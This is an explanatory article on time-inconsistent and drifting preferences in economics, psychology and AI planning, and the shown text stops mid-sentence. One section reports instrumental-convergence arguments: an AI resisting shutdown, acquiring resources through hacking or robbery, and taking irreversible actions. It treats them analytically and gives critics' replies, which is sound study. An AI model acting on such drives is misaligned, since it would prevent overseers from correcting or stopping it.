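# Agents with inconsistent or drifting preferences, and the harm they can do

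## What it means for preferences to be inconsistent over time or to drift

An agent is anything that chooses between outcomes, such as a person, an animal or a computer program. Its preferences are time-inconsistent if its ranking of two future options reverses as they draw near, even though it has learned nothing new. For example, a person may resolve in March to start saving in April, then in April prefer to start in May. Economists have analysed such reversals since the 1950s, and psychologists have produced them in both pigeons and people. In preference drift, by contrast, the agent comes to want something else. Both kinds of change matter to researchers on artificial intelligence (AI), because some of their best-known arguments rest on the assumption that an agent's goal does not change.

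### Utility, delay and the discount function

Economists describe what an agent wants with a utility function, u, which gives each outcome a number, higher for outcomes the agent likes better. To compare outcomes on different dates they add a discount function, d(t), which is the weight the agent gives now to a reward that arrives after a delay t. A reward available at once has weight 1. An agent standing at date τ values a plan by weighting what it will get on each date and adding up:

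U_τ = Σ d(t − τ) · u(x_t)

Here x_t is what the plan delivers on date t, and the sum runs over all dates from τ onward. As time passes, τ increases, so the delay until each date shortens and that date's weight changes, but the function u stays the same.

Most of the literature uses one of three forms for d(t). Exponential discounting sets d(t) = γ^t, with γ between 0 and 1. If γ is 0.9 and the unit is a day, each extra day of waiting removes a tenth of the remaining value, whether that day is tomorrow or ten years away. The economist Paul Samuelson introduced this form in 1937 for convenience and stressed that its assumptions were arbitrary. *Time Consistent Discounting* (Lattimore and Hutter, 2011) gives a better reason for using it, which is that an agent would discount this way if it faced a constant chance 1 − γ of dying at each step and did not care what happened afterwards.

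Hyperbolic discounting sets d(t) = 1/(1 + kt), where a larger k means less patience. The curve falls steeply at first and then flattens. With k = 1 and t measured in days, waiting one day halves the value of a reward, but after ten days, waiting one more reduces the remaining value by only a twelfth.

Present bias, or β-δ discounting, is a simplification of hyperbolic discounting that economists find easier to work with. The present has weight 1, and a date t periods later has weight β·δ^t, with β below 1. The agent discounts exponentially between future dates but also multiplies the weight of every future date by the extra factor β.

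### One reversal, worked through

*An AGI with Time-Inconsistent Preferences* (Miller and Yampolskiy, 2019) gives a small example in which a reward t days away is multiplied by the hyperbolic weight 1/(1 + t). (AGI is artificial general intelligence, a machine with roughly the full range of human abilities.) On Monday, the agent knows that on Tuesday it will choose between a reward of 16 that day and a reward of 30 on Wednesday. The 16 is one day away and worth ½ × 16 = 8, while the 30 is two days away and worth ⅓ × 30 = 10, so the agent hopes that it will wait. On Tuesday, the 16 is available immediately and worth 16, while the 30 is one day away and worth ½ × 30 = 15, so the agent takes the 16.

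Here is the same choice under the other two discount functions, with parameters chosen so that all three give tomorrow a weight of one half.

| Discount function | Monday's value of 16 on Tuesday | Monday's value of 30 on Wednesday | Tuesday's value of 16 now | Tuesday's value of 30 tomorrow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hyperbolic, k = 1 | 8 | 10 | 16 | 15 |
| β-δ, with β = ½ and δ = 1 | 8 | 15 | 16 | 15 |
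| Exponential, γ = ½ | 8 | 7.5 | 16 | 15 |

All three agents take the 16 on Tuesday, but on Monday only the exponential agent wanted to. It is very impatient, but in the same way on both days.

The choice reverses because the weight of Wednesday relative to Tuesday changes. For the hyperbolic agent, that ratio is ⅓ ÷ ½, or two thirds, when it looks ahead from Monday, and one half when Tuesday arrives. The agent waits if the ratio exceeds 16/30, about 0.53, so on Monday it prefers to wait, but on Tuesday it takes the smaller reward. If the smaller reward had been 12, the agent would have waited on both days. Hyperbolic discounters therefore reverse only those choices where the smaller reward divided by the larger falls between the earlier and later ratios of the weights.

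### Why exponential discounting escapes

The economist Robert Strotz proved the general result in *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization* (1956). He imagined a consumer who spreads a fixed stock of goods over a period and keeps reconsidering the plan. He found that the consumer will confirm the original plan every time only if the weight on the future falls at a constant rate. In his example, someone who decides in 1956 how to divide consumption between 1957 and 1958 will stand by that decision in 1957 if the two years have the same relative importance then as they did in 1956.

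On Monday the agent compares Tuesday with Wednesday using the ratio d(2)/d(1). On Tuesday it makes the same comparison using d(1)/d(0). If those ratios differ, some pair of rewards will have a ratio that falls between them, as 16/30 did, and the agent's preference between those rewards will reverse. The agent can avoid every reversal only if each day's weight is the same multiple γ of the previous day's weight, however far off the two days are. Since d(0) = 1, d(1) = γ, d(2) = γ², and so on, which is exponential discounting. An agent that does not discount at all is the special case γ = 1.

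The result covers agents whose weights depend on delay alone. Strotz distinguished delay from the calendar date. He might give extra weight to drinking champagne on 26 September because it is his birthday, but this causes no inconsistency, since the extra weight does not change as the day approaches. Lattimore and Hutter later worked out the condition for agents whose discounting changes with age, as when people grow less short-sighted. Such an agent is consistent if, at any later time, its weights on the remaining dates are its original weights multiplied by some constant. An agent that cares equally about every year until 2050 and not at all about later ones meets this condition, even though its discounting is not exponential. An agent that always cares about only the next ten years does not, because as time passes it starts to care about years it previously gave no weight.

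### Pigeons, people and the hyperbola

Exponential discounting is the standard assumption, but it fits the behaviour of animals and people badly. In an experiment published in 1974, George Ainslie let pigeons peck a key for a small, immediate food reward or wait for a larger one. Most of the birds pecked on more than 95% of trials. Ainslie then added a second key, which lit up earlier and removed the tempting option if the bird pecked it. Three of the ten pigeons learned to peck this key consistently, and they did not peck it when it left the temptation in place. Other experimenters let pigeons choose, some seconds ahead, between keeping both options open and committing to the larger, later reward. The birds committed when the lead time was long, but when it was short they kept both options open and then took the small reward.

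People show a similar pattern when asked about money. Many of Ainslie's subjects preferred $50 immediately to $100 in six months, but did not prefer $50 in three months to $100 in nine. Richard Thaler reported in 1981 that subjects were indifferent between $15 immediately and $30 after three months, $60 after a year or $100 after three years. The annual discount rate implied by those answers falls from 277% to 139% to 63% as the delay grows, whereas an exponential discounter's rate would stay the same. Many later studies found that a hyperbola fits such choices better than an exponential curve, and the hyperbola became a standard model of impatience.

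The human evidence is weaker than it looks, though. *A Derivation of Exponential Temporal Discounting from Temporal Neutrality* points out that most of these experiments ask all their questions on a single day. A subject who would take $100 now over $120 next week, but would wait the extra week if both payments were a year away, has not yet changed her mind, and may still be willing to wait when the year is up. To infer a reversal, the experimenter has to assume that she will judge delays next year as she does today. In the few studies that questioned people again later, a substantial number judged them differently. Ainslie's pigeons are better evidence in this respect than the questionnaires, because the same bird committed itself to waiting at one time and gave in at another, when it had no way to commit itself.

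### New information, inconsistency and drift

An agent that changes its mind between Monday and Tuesday need not be time-inconsistent, because it may have learned something. If it learns on Tuesday morning that whoever owes the money is close to bankruptcy, and so takes the 16, it is making the choice it would have wanted on Monday had it known.

An agent that is only responding to information can even look like a hyperbolic discounter. Suppose an agent does not mind waiting but thinks the payer may go bankrupt, at a constant rate it does not know. If its uncertainty about the rate follows an exponential distribution with a mean of one per day, the chance it assigns to being paid after t days is exactly 1/(1 + t). On Monday it ranks the options just as Miller and Yampolskiy's agent does, 10 against 8, so no one could tell the two agents apart by questioning them only on that day. By Tuesday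 the payer has survived a day, which is evidence that the rate is low. The agent now puts the chance of payment on Wednesday at two thirds, values the 30 at 20, and waits.

An agent is time-inconsistent if it abandons its earlier plans even though its information and utility function haven't changed. Strotz's consumer drops yesterday's plan with no new knowledge and no unexpected change of taste, because "to-day he is a different person with a new discount function". The new function is the old one moved forward in time, so anyone who knows it on Monday can calculate what the agent will do on Tuesday. Economists call the agent sophisticated if it can foresee this itself, and naive if it can't. The agent wants money on both days, but its Monday and Tuesday selves disagree about how much a day's wait should count.

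In preference drift, the utility function itself changes, so u needs its own time index. *The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom 2012) describes someone who decides to have a child and expects to come to love it for its own sake, though the person may not much like children when deciding. The later self values something the earlier self does not, and the earlier self's attitude to delay would not reveal this. Some drift is foreseeable, as in this example, but much of it presumably is not, and an agent cannot plan around a change it does not foresee. An agent may also drift and discount hyperbolically at once, in which case observers will have trouble telling which of the two caused a given change of plan.

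An agent with inconsistent or drifting preferences can still be intelligent. Miller and Yampolskiy argue that time-inconsistent preferences are not irrational as economists define the word, since at any given moment the agent can have a complete and coherent ranking of its options and choose the best one. The usual objection is that someone could exploit the reversals, for instance by selling the agent a plan on Monday and charging it to switch on Tuesday. Losing money this way might give the agent a reason to change, but it could still be very good at getting what it wants at each moment. Bostrom makes a similar point with the philosopher Derek Parfit's example of a man who cares about his pains and pleasures in the normal way, except that he is indifferent to any that will fall on a future Tuesday. Such a man could still be excellent at prediction and planning.

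### The argument from a fixed goal

Inconsistent or drifting preferences become a safety concern when an agent is skilled at planning. Omohundro (2007) argued in *The Basic AI Drives* that advanced AI systems would develop certain "drives" whatever their goals, meaning tendencies that will be present unless something explicitly counteracts them. Omohundro (2013), in *Rational agents have universal drives*, gives the example of a robot whose utility function rewards only winning chess games. It can't win games if someone unplugs it, so it has a reason to prevent that. More computing power and more money for chess tutors would help it win, so it also has a reason to acquire both, by breaking into computers or robbing banks if nothing in its utility function counts against doing so.

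Bostrom generalised the argument and called it instrumental convergence. He argued that certain intermediate aims make an agent more likely to succeed across a wide range of final goals and situations, so many intelligent agents will probably pursue them. These aims include survival, resources, better technology and keeping one's present goals, though *A timing problem for instrumental convergence (2025)* disputes the last.

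Critics have since questioned whether agents will pursue something just because it is useful to them. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, says that money would help with many of his goals, but he still would not rob a bank because he also cares about other things. He adds that the arguments tend to model AI systems as goal optimisers, which they may not be. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, finds some truth in the claim that power is a convergent aim, but doubts that it is much use for predicting what an agent with unknown goals will do, unless that agent has a good chance of gaining near-absolute power. Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence*, finds that an agent with randomly chosen desires would be biased towards certain kinds of choice, including those that leave less to chance.

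Bostrom argues that an agent has reason to preserve itself because, if it still exists next year, it can act then to advance its present goal. This assumes that its later self will still want to advance that goal. On Monday, Miller and Yampolskiy's agent knows that its Tuesday self will take the 16, an outcome it values at 8 when it could have had 10. But it would get less than 8 if someone switched it off on Monday night, so it still has a reason to stay in operation. Drift could weaken Bostrom's argument more, since a later self with different goals might use whatever the agent had saved for something the agent opposes. It is therefore unclear whether an agent without one fixed goal would still seek resources and protect itself, and the answer may differ between an agent that is only impatient and one whose goals drift.

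Here, an agent's capacity for harm means the extent to which it gathers resources, resists correction (including being switched off) and takes irreversible actions. Resources increase the effects of whatever the agent does, including its mistakes. Resistance to correction stops other people from fixing those mistakes. Irreversible actions matter especially for agents with inconsistent or drifting preferences, because the effects remain after the preference that led to them has gone. All three are matters of degree, and small amounts are ordinary. People save for retirement and sign contracts they cannot get out of. Thorstad insists on this point against the more alarming versions of instrumental convergence. Showing that an agent has a reason to want some resources does not show that it has a reason to take everyone else's, so the larger claim needs further argument.

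## How naive, sophisticated and resolute agents plan

An agent whose ranking of its options will reverse has to act on one of the two rankings. *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Agents with Non-Exponential Discounting* (Skalse and Abate, 2025) defines three ways of doing this, in order to study how well an algorithm can infer such an agent's preferences from its behaviour. Each is a procedure for choosing a policy, a rule that gives an action for every situation the agent might reach.

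A resolute agent calculates only once, at the start. It values every available course of action, using delays measured from that moment, and picks the best. It then follows that plan to the end, even where its later preferences favour something else.

A naive agent starts with the same calculation but takes only the first step of the plan. It then measures every delay again from its new position, works out a new best plan and takes the first step of that one. It never takes into account that it will recalculate.

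A sophisticated agent plans backwards from the last decision it could face. It works out what it will prefer at that point and treats that choice as settled. Then it moves to the decision before, finds the best action given what will follow, and repeats this until it reaches the present.

### The gym membership

Skalse and Abate's example is an agent deciding whether to join a gym. Buying a membership has a reward of −1, exercising −16 and enjoying the benefits 30, and these come one step apart. The agent can also go home, for a reward of 0, either before buying or before exercising. It discounts hyperbolically with weight 1/(1 + t), so at the start the full plan is worth

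−1 + ½(−16) + ⅓(30) = −1 − 8 + 10 = 1

That is better than going home. But once the agent has bought the membership, the rest of the plan is worth −16 + ½(30) = −1, which is worse than going home.

The naive agent buys the membership, then recalculates and goes home. The sophisticated agent foresees that it would do the same, so it compares −1 for buying with 0 for not buying, and doesn't buy. The resolute agent buys the membership and exercises, although by then it would rather not. By the preferences all three had at the start, the resolute agent gets 1, the sophisticated agent 0 and the naive agent −1.

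Under exponential discounting, where rankings never reverse merely because time passes, the three procedures always give the same result, as Skalse and Abate prove.

A naive or sophisticated agent can choose based only on its present situation, but a resolute agent may also need to know how long ago it started, because its original weights depend on the elapsed time. A program with no record of that time therefore cannot always be resolute.

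Sophistication may not determine what an agent does. Skalse and Abate prove that two sophisticated policies for the same problem can differ in value, because the agent may value some actions equally. Suppose that on Tuesday a hyperbolic agent can take 15 at once or 30 on Wednesday, which it will then value equally, and that on Monday it can take 9 instead of waiting for either. On Monday the 30 is worth 10 and the 15 is worth 7.5. If the agent expects its Tuesday self to hold out for the 30, it should turn down the 9, and if it expects its Tuesday self to take the 15, it should accept. Either expectation is correct if the Tuesday self would act accordingly, so two agents with identical preferences and perfect foresight can behave differently. Skalse and Abate get a single answer by requiring the agent to choose at random among equally good actions. Waiting is then worth 8.75, so the agent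 takes the 9.

### Planning as a route through a graph

The gym example has only two decisions. To study longer projects, Kleinberg and Oren (2014), in *Time-Inconsistent Planning*, represent a task as a graph. Each node is a state of progress, each edge is a step with a cost, and the agent has to get from the start to the goal. They use present bias with no other discounting, so the agent counts the next step at its full cost and multiplies the cost of every later step by β. At each node, their naive agent finds the route with the lowest perceived cost, takes one step along it and then plans again.

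In their opening example β is ½ and there are three routes. Routes B and C share their first step.

| Route | Cost of each step | True total | Cost as it looks from the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 16, 2, 2 | 20 | 18 |
| B | 8, 8, 8 | 24 | 16 |
| C | 8, 2, 16 | 26 | 17 |

The naive agent starts on B. After one step, the rest of B appears to cost 8 + ½(8) = 12 and the rest of C appears to cost 2 + ½(16) = 10, so the agent switches to C. Its total cost is 26, the highest possible.

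A resolute agent would stay on B and pay 24, which is still more than 20 because the preferences it sticks to were biased from the start. A sophisticated agent foresees that it would switch from B to C, so it compares C at 17 with A at 18 and chooses C. It also pays 26, but knows in advance that it will.

### Procrastination, and acting too soon

Economists had already found that foresight can help or hurt. In *Doing It Now or Later* (1999), O'Donoghue and Rabin imagine someone who goes to the cinema every Saturday. The films over the next four weeks are worth 3, 5, 8 and 13 to this person, who must miss one to write a report that is equally useful whenever it is done. In a second version, instead of a report to write, the person has a single free ticket and must choose which film to see. Everyone with present bias has β = ½.

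| Agent | Film missed for the report | Film seen with the ticket |
|---|---|---|
| No present bias | 3 (week 1) | 13 (week 4) |
| Resolute | 5 (week 2) | 13 (week 4) |
| Naive | 13 (week 4) | 8 (week 3) |
| Sophisticated | 5 (week 2) | 3 (week 1) |

The naive agent puts off the report in week 1 because missing a film worth 3 now feels worse than missing one worth 5 next week, which it counts as 2.5. It makes the same comparison in week 2 (5 against 4) and week 3 (8 against 6.5), each time expecting to do the report the following Saturday. The sophisticated agent knows that if it reaches week 3, it will wait until week 4. So in week 2 it compares losing 5 now with losing 13 later, which it counts as 6.5, and does the report.

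With the free ticket, the same foresight leaves the sophisticated agent with the worst film. It knows that in week 3 it would take the film worth 8 rather than wait for the one worth 13. In week 2 it would therefore take the film worth 5, because waiting would get it only the 8, which counts as 4. So in week 1 it takes the film worth 3, because waiting would get it only the 5, which counts as 2.5. The naive agent does better because it wrongly believes it will hold out for the best film, so it waits until week 3 and takes the film worth 8.

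O'Donoghue and Rabin prove that even a very slight present bias can cause severe harm. They cap every cost and reward, so that no single bad choice can do much damage when β is close to 1. When the costs come first and the rewards later, a naive agent can still suffer the largest loss the cap allows, given enough periods, because it keeps repeating a small mistake. A sophisticated agent makes at most one such mistake, since it knows exactly how long it will delay. When the rewards come first, the naive agent makes only one mistake, but the sophisticated agent can suffer the largest loss, because its small losses add up as it reasons back from the end.

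Harm here means loss measured by counting all periods equally. O'Donoghue and Rabin defend that standard but admit that it is open to dispute, since the self that enjoys the film today would reject it. They also report a weaker result that does not depend on this standard. When costs come first, naive agents sometimes choose something that all their selves would want to exchange for the same alternative, but sophisticated agents never do. When rewards come first, the reverse is true.

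Foresight can also hide an agent's bias towards the present by making the agent look diligent. In another of their examples, someone has to write a paper on Friday, Saturday or Sunday, and Saturday is the best day. A sophisticated agent writes it on Friday because it knows that on Saturday it would put the paper off until Sunday.

### The worst cases

Kleinberg and Oren start from a story the economist George Akerlof told about himself. He had a package to send, and every day he decided to send it the next day. If sending it costs c, each day's delay costs x, and the agent multiplies present costs by b (where b = 1/β), the agent will put it off whenever (b − 1)c is more than x. With c = 10, x = 1 and b = 1.2, sending the package today feels like a cost of 12, while sending it tomorrow looks like a cost of 11, including the delay. A naive agent with a hundred days to send it will accumulate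 about 100 in delay costs and still incur the cost of 10 it was putting off.

The loss is much greater if the task gets harder over time. Suppose β is ½ and a task that takes 1 unit of effort today takes 50% more each day. Tomorrow's effort of 1.5 counts as 0.75, so the naive agent waits, and it reasons the same way every day. After ten days the task takes about 58 units, and after twenty about 3,300. A weaker bias only slows this down. With β = 0.95 and effort that rises 4% a day, the agent still waits every day, and after a hundred days the task takes fifty times the original effort. The naive agent's total effort, as a multiple of the minimum possible, can grow exponentially with the number of states in the task.

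Kleinberg and Oren also prove that if a naive agent's costs grow exponentially with the size of a task, the task must contain a large copy of Akerlof's problem. This copy has a long chain of postponements and a separate way to finish from each point along it.

Kleinberg, Oren and Raghavan (2016), in *Planning Problems for Sophisticated Agents with Present Bias*, studied sophisticated agents on the same graphs and found that their total effort is never more than b = 1/β times the minimum, however large the task. The limit is double the minimum when β = ½ and about 11% above it when β = 0.9.

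The proof works backward from the goal. Suppose the bound already holds at every later node. If the agent takes the first step of the lowest-cost route, it counts that step at b times its cost, and it knows that the rest will cost at most b times the lowest possible cost from there. Taking that step therefore looks at most b times as costly as the lowest-cost route is. The agent will take a different step only if that looks no worse. Since it never underestimates a cost, its actual cost stays within the same limit.

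A sophisticated agent can do worse than a naive one on a particular task. Suppose b is 2 and there are two routes. The first begins with a step costing 100, after which the agent can finish at once at a cost of 1 or later at a cost of 1.9. The second costs nothing now and 201.8 later. The naive agent expects to finish at once, so it estimates the first route's cost as 200 + 1 = 201 and takes that route. It then puts off finishing, which brings its actual cost to 101.9. The sophisticated agent foresees the delay and the extra 0.9, so it estimates the first route's cost as 201.9 and chooses the second. Its actual cost is 201.8, nearly twice the naive agent's.

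The bound also depends on the agent knowing how biased it is. O'Donoghue and Rabin introduced the partly naive agent, which knows it is biased but may misjudge how much. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that if such an agent underestimates its bias at all, the effort it spends can again grow exponentially. This can happen when the effort a task requires grows each day by a factor between the bias the agent thinks it has and its actual bias. Each day the agent puts the task off, believing that the growing effort will make it act the next day. An agent that overestimates its bias is much safer, since its effort exceeds the minimum by at most a factor equal to the bias it believes it has. Kleinberg and colleagues cite evidence that people mostly underestimate their bias. O'Donoghue and Rabin's *Choice and Procrastination* shows that a partly naive person may also pass up a good project because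 they plan to do a better one that they will never finish, so giving someone more options can start them procrastinating.

All these bounds are about costs. When the task is to collect rewards, Kleinberg and colleagues find the same reversal as in the cinema example. A naive agent always gets at least 1/b of the best possible total, while a sophisticated agent may get an exponentially small share. Suppose a prize of 1 grows by half each day for ten days, and b = 2. The naive agent waits until the ninth day and takes about 38 out of a possible 58. The sophisticated agent works out that it would take the prize on the ninth day, therefore on the eighth, and so on back to the start, so it takes the prize of 1 immediately.

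### Giving up halfway

So far the agent has had to reach the goal. If it can quit, present bias may also lead it to abandon the goal after putting effort into it. Kleinberg and Oren describe a student on a three-week course who must complete two projects to earn a reward worth 16 units of effort. A week with no project takes 1 unit, a week with one takes 4 and a week with both takes 9. A naive student with β = ½ does neither project in the first two weeks, and by the second week plans to do both in the third. In the third week the work takes 9 units, but the reward counts as only 8 because it is still in the future, so the student drops out. If the teacher makes the first project due by the end of week 2, the student does one project in each of the last two weeks and passes.

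A sophisticated student would pass without the deadline. In week 2 this student knows that leaving both projects to the end means dropping out, so they must choose between doing one now and failing the course. Kleinberg and colleagues point out that sophisticated agents never start something they will later abandon, because they can tell in advance whether they will finish.

This makes them harder to motivate in one respect. In an example from Kleinberg and colleagues with b = 2, a sophisticated agent will take on a task for a reward of 9 or 11 but not for 10. Getting halfway costs 3, and finishing from there costs 3 at once or 5 after a delay. With a reward of 9, the agent would never finish if it delayed, because the last step would feel like 10. It knows it will finish promptly, so the whole task seems to cost 6 + 3 = 9. A reward of 10 is just enough to make finishing late worthwhile,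 so the agent expects to delay. That raises the apparent cost to 6 + 5 = 11, and it refuses to start.

### How a learning system can come to plan this way

A program could be written to follow any of these procedures, or it could learn to. In reinforcement learning, a program improves by trial and error at collecting reward. Standard methods estimate an action's value as its immediate reward plus γ times the value of the best action at the next step. This shortcut requires exponential discounting, because only then is the rest of a plan always worth the same fraction of what it will be worth one step later. The hyperbolic agent in the gym example values exercising and its benefits at −8 + 10 = 2 from the start, but at −1 once it has bought the membership, and multiplying −1 by a positive γ cannot give 2.

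Fedus, Gelada and colleagues (2019) found a way round this in *Hyperbolic Discounting and Learning over Multiple Horizons*. Their program learns many exponential values for each action at once, each with a different γ, and combines them. This works because the average of γ^t over all values of γ from 0 to 1 is exactly 1/(1 + t), which is ½ for a delay of one step and ⅓ for a delay of two. Other weightings give hyperbolas with other values of k, and some give different curves. A program can learn only a limited number of values, so it approximates the curve. They showed the method working in a small test environment where longer paths led to larger rewards but exposed the agent to a risk of unknown size at every step.

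They also found that learning over several time horizons at once often improved Rainbow, a strong program for playing Atari games, whether or not the program used the hyperbolic average to choose its actions. Developers might therefore build in many discount rates just to improve performance. That alone would not make a program time-inconsistent, since it could still act on only one of them.

If a program does act on the average, it is less clear which of the three procedures it would follow. Lesmana and Pun (2021), in *A Subgame Perfect Equilibrium Reinforcement Learning Approach to Time-inconsistent Problems*, say that nobody knows in what sense, if any, its policy is optimal. Part of the difficulty may be that the usual method, Q-learning, values each action as if the best actions will follow it, and which actions are best can depend on γ. In the gym example, estimates with γ above 8/15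 are calculated as if the agent will exercise after buying, because −16 + 30γ is then more than 0, and those with γ below 8/15 as if it will go home. An average of the two therefore combines futures that cannot both happen.

Lesmana and Pun instead train a program to be sophisticated. They treat the agent at each time as a separate player in a game and look for an equilibrium, which is a policy that no player would want to depart from given what the later players will do. Ordinary training may not find one, because when preferences are inconsistent, improving the choice in one situation can make the policy as a whole worse. If the gym agent switches from exercising to going home, the policy's value after buying rises from −1 to 0, but its value at the start falls from 1 to −1. Lesmana and Pun's algorithm therefore settles the last decision first and works backwards, judging each change only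 by the preferences the agent has when it makes that decision. They prove that the algorithm reaches an equilibrium in problems of fixed length, and test it on choosing an investment portfolio.

In the portfolio problem, the inconsistency comes from the investor's dislike of variance, not from discounting. Lesmana and Pun warn that any change to a consistent objective may make it inconsistent, including the adjustments engineers routinely make to rewards so that a program behaves as they intended. A developer could therefore produce a time-inconsistent agent unintentionally.

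### From naive to sophisticated

A naive agent that meets the same problem repeatedly might notice that it does not do what it planned. Hu and Zhou (2024), in *From Time-inconsistency to Time-consistency for Optimal Stopping Problems*, turn this idea into a procedure for problems where the agent decides only when to stop. The agent records what it did at each point. On the next round, it assumes that its later selves will do the same and chooses its best action accordingly. It repeats this until its behaviour matches its plans.

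If the agent faces the problem at times 0 to T, it becomes fully sophisticated after at most T − 1 rounds. The naive agent already makes the last real decision correctly, because only the forced ending comes after it, and each round corrects at least one earlier decision. Fewer rounds are often enough. Suppose β is ½, a chore has a disutility of 10, and its reward falls by 3 with each period of delay. The agent will accept a delay of three periods but not four. With twenty dates to choose from, Hu and Zhou's formula gives eight rounds, while the maximum is eighteen.

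In O'Donoghue and Rabin's report example, the procedure takes two rounds. At first the agent waits until week 4. It then sees that if it waits in week 1, it will miss the film worth 13, so it resolves to do the report in week 1, or in week 2 if it hasn't done it by then. But once it expects to do the report in week 2, it can safely put it off in week 1. This is the sophisticated policy, and the agent misses the film worth 5 instead of the one worth 13.

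With the free ticket, each round of learning makes the agent's view of itself more accurate but leads it to choose a worse film. The naive agent sees the film worth 8. After one round, it sees the film worth 5 because it now knows that it will not wait for the best one. After two rounds, it sees the film worth 3.

The procedure assumes that the agent meets the same problem again and again and knows what it would have done even at points it never reached. For example, an agent that writes its report in week 1 does not find out what it would have done in week 3. Even repeated experience may not be enough, at least for people. O'Donoghue and Rabin remark that people can know very well that they tend to be too optimistic about finishing projects and still be too optimistic about the current one.

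### Competence at long plans

Whether a time-inconsistent agent can carry out a long plan depends heavily on how the plan is laid out. A naive agent that can quit will keep to a route as long as the effort of the next step is no more than β times the difference between the reward and the total effort of the later steps. It can finish a very long project made up of small steps and still give up on a short one whose final step takes a lot of effort. It does worst when it can always put the work off and the penalty for delay gradually grows. The bounds describe the worst possible tasks, and Kleinberg and colleagues leave open how these agents would do on typical ones.

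Getting better at predicting its own future choices can either help or hurt an agent with inconsistent preferences. It protects the agent from runaway losses and half-finished projects, but it can also make the agent settle for a small gain when waiting would have brought a much larger one. To get the larger gain, an agent that predicts its own choices accurately needs some way to hold itself to a plan, such as a commitment device or a design that makes it resolute. A resolute agent with hyperbolic preferences can carry out long plans as reliably as an exponential one, sticking to whatever it judged best at the start.

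Time inconsistency therefore won't reliably keep a capable agent from completing ambitious projects. The projects it abandons can also do harm. The naive agent in the gym example has already paid for its membership when it changes its mind, and an agent working on a larger scale may have done something it cannot undo.

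## Whether present-biased agents still accumulate resources

Ambitious projects usually need resources, and an agent that overweights the present might spend what it has instead of accumulating more. Economists study this as a saving problem. In each period, an agent with wealth W consumes an amount c and invests the rest at a return r, so it begins the next period with (1 + r)(W − c). It cannot commit its later selves to a plan, so each of them chooses how much to consume.

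### The share an agent consumes

The problem is easiest to solve when utility is logarithmic, u(c) = log c. Every doubling of consumption then adds the same amount of utility, so an extra unit matters less to an agent that already consumes a lot.

Suppose each later self will consume some fixed fraction of the wealth it finds. If the agent leaves 10% more wealth, consumption will be 10% higher on every later date, which adds log 1.1 to the utility of each date whatever those fractions are. The agent therefore needs to know only the total weight it gives to the future. For an agent with β-δ discounting, that is

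B = βδ + βδ² + βδ³ + … = βδ/(1 − δ)

Leaving out terms that its choice cannot affect, the agent picks c to maximise log c + B·log(W − c). At the best choice, one more unit consumed adds as much as one more unit saved, so 1/c = B/(W − c), and

c/W = 1/(1 + B) = (1 − δ)/(1 − δ + βδ)

Each later self faces the same problem and consumes the same share, so the fractions are fixed, as the argument assumed. *On a Simple Equilibrium with Heterogeneous Quasi-Hyperbolic Discounting Agents* (Drugeon and Wigniolle, 2018) derives the same formula for a sophisticated agent by solving backward from a final period and then letting the number of periods go to infinity.

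Under logarithmic utility, an agent's predictions about what its later selves will consume don't affect how much it consumes now. A naive agent therefore saves the same share of its resources as a sophisticated one, even though its predictions are wrong. The economist Robert Pollak proved this in 1968, and Groneck, Ludwig and Zimper (2024) note in *Who saves more, the naive or the sophisticated agent?* that his result holds for any discount function.

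With δ = 0.99, β = 0.7 and a return of 5%, B is 69.3 and the agent consumes 1/70.3 of its wealth each period, or 1.42%. Without present bias it would consume 1%. After 100 periods its wealth has grown about 31-fold, compared with 48-fold without present bias. With β = 0.5 its wealth would still grow 18-fold, and β would have to fall to about 0.2 before wealth stopped growing.

The naive agent expects to do better than this. It plans to consume 1.42% now and 1% in every later period, which would give it almost the full 48-fold growth, but each later self also consumes 1.42%. A resolute agent makes the same plan and carries it out.

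### An agent that looks exponential

An exponential agent with discount factor γ consumes the share 1 − γ. The present-biased agent therefore saves exactly like an exponential one with γ = βδ/(1 − δ + βδ), which is 0.986 in this example. It behaves like a slightly less patient agent than an exponential one with its δ of 0.99, and an observer could not tell from its savings record that its preferences are inconsistent.

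Barro (1999), in *Ramsey Meets Laibson in the Neoclassical Growth Model*, proved this for a whole economy, where the return on capital depends on how much everyone saves. If households have declining discount rates, logarithmic utility and no commitment devices, the economy develops exactly as it would if they were somewhat less patient exponential discounters. With a long-run discount rate of 2% a year and β between a half and two thirds, they save as if they discounted at a constant 3% to 4%. Under logarithmic utility, they save the same amount whether they are naive or sophisticated. Barro derives their behaviour as an equilibrium between successive selves, which makes them sophisticated, but Borissov, Pakhnin and Wendner, in *The Neoclassical Growth Model with Time-Inconsistent Decision Making and Perfect Foresight*, read them as naive and argue that later economists mistook them for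 sophisticated.

### How much weight the far future keeps

Barro's result extends beyond present bias to any discount function. An agent with logarithmic utility consumes a share of its wealth equal to one divided by the sum of the weights it gives to all dates, with the present weighted 1. This share can be small even for an agent that discounts steeply at first, if it gives some weight to a great many distant dates.

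Under hyperbolic discounting with k = 0.1, a reward one period away has a weight of 1/1.1, or about 0.91, and a reward 100 periods away has a weight of 1/11, or about 0.09. An exponential agent with γ = 0.909 gives the same weight to a reward one period away, but its weight for a reward 100 periods away is 0.909^100, or about 0.00007. The two agents would give the same answer to a question about waiting one period, but the hyperbolic agent gives over a thousand times as much weight to what happens in 100 periods.

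This makes a large difference to saving. Suppose both agents have 1,000 periods left and earn 5%. The exponential agent's weights add up to 11, so it consumes 9.1% of its wealth each period, which is more than it earns. After 100 periods it has about a hundredth of what it started with. The hyperbolic agent's weights add up to about 47, so it consumes a little over 2% each period, and its wealth grows about 15-fold over the same time.

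The longer the agent's future, the more it saves. With 10,000 periods left, the hyperbolic agent would consume only 1.4% of its resources. With no end date, the formula breaks down because the weights add up to infinity and the share the agent should consume falls to zero. Barro avoids this by assuming the discount rate falls only to some level above zero.

The comparison depends on the delay at which the two discount curves meet. An exponential agent that gave the same weight as the hyperbolic agent, 0.09, to a delay of 100 periods would be more patient over short delays and would consume at a similar rate, about 2.4% a period. Hyperbolic discounters are therefore not especially patient in general. But anyone who measured a hyperbolic agent's patience over short delays and assumed exponential discounting would badly underestimate how much it will accumulate.

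### Other utility functions

Economists often replace log c with c^(1−θ)/(1−θ), where a higher θ means a stronger preference for spreading consumption evenly over time. Logarithmic utility is the case θ = 1. Borissov and colleagues give the share that a naive agent consumes under this function when the return is constant, and Drugeon and Wigniolle give an equation for the sophisticated agent's share. With δ = 0.99, a 5% return and β = 0.7 for the three agents that have present bias, wealth grows over 100 periods by these factors:

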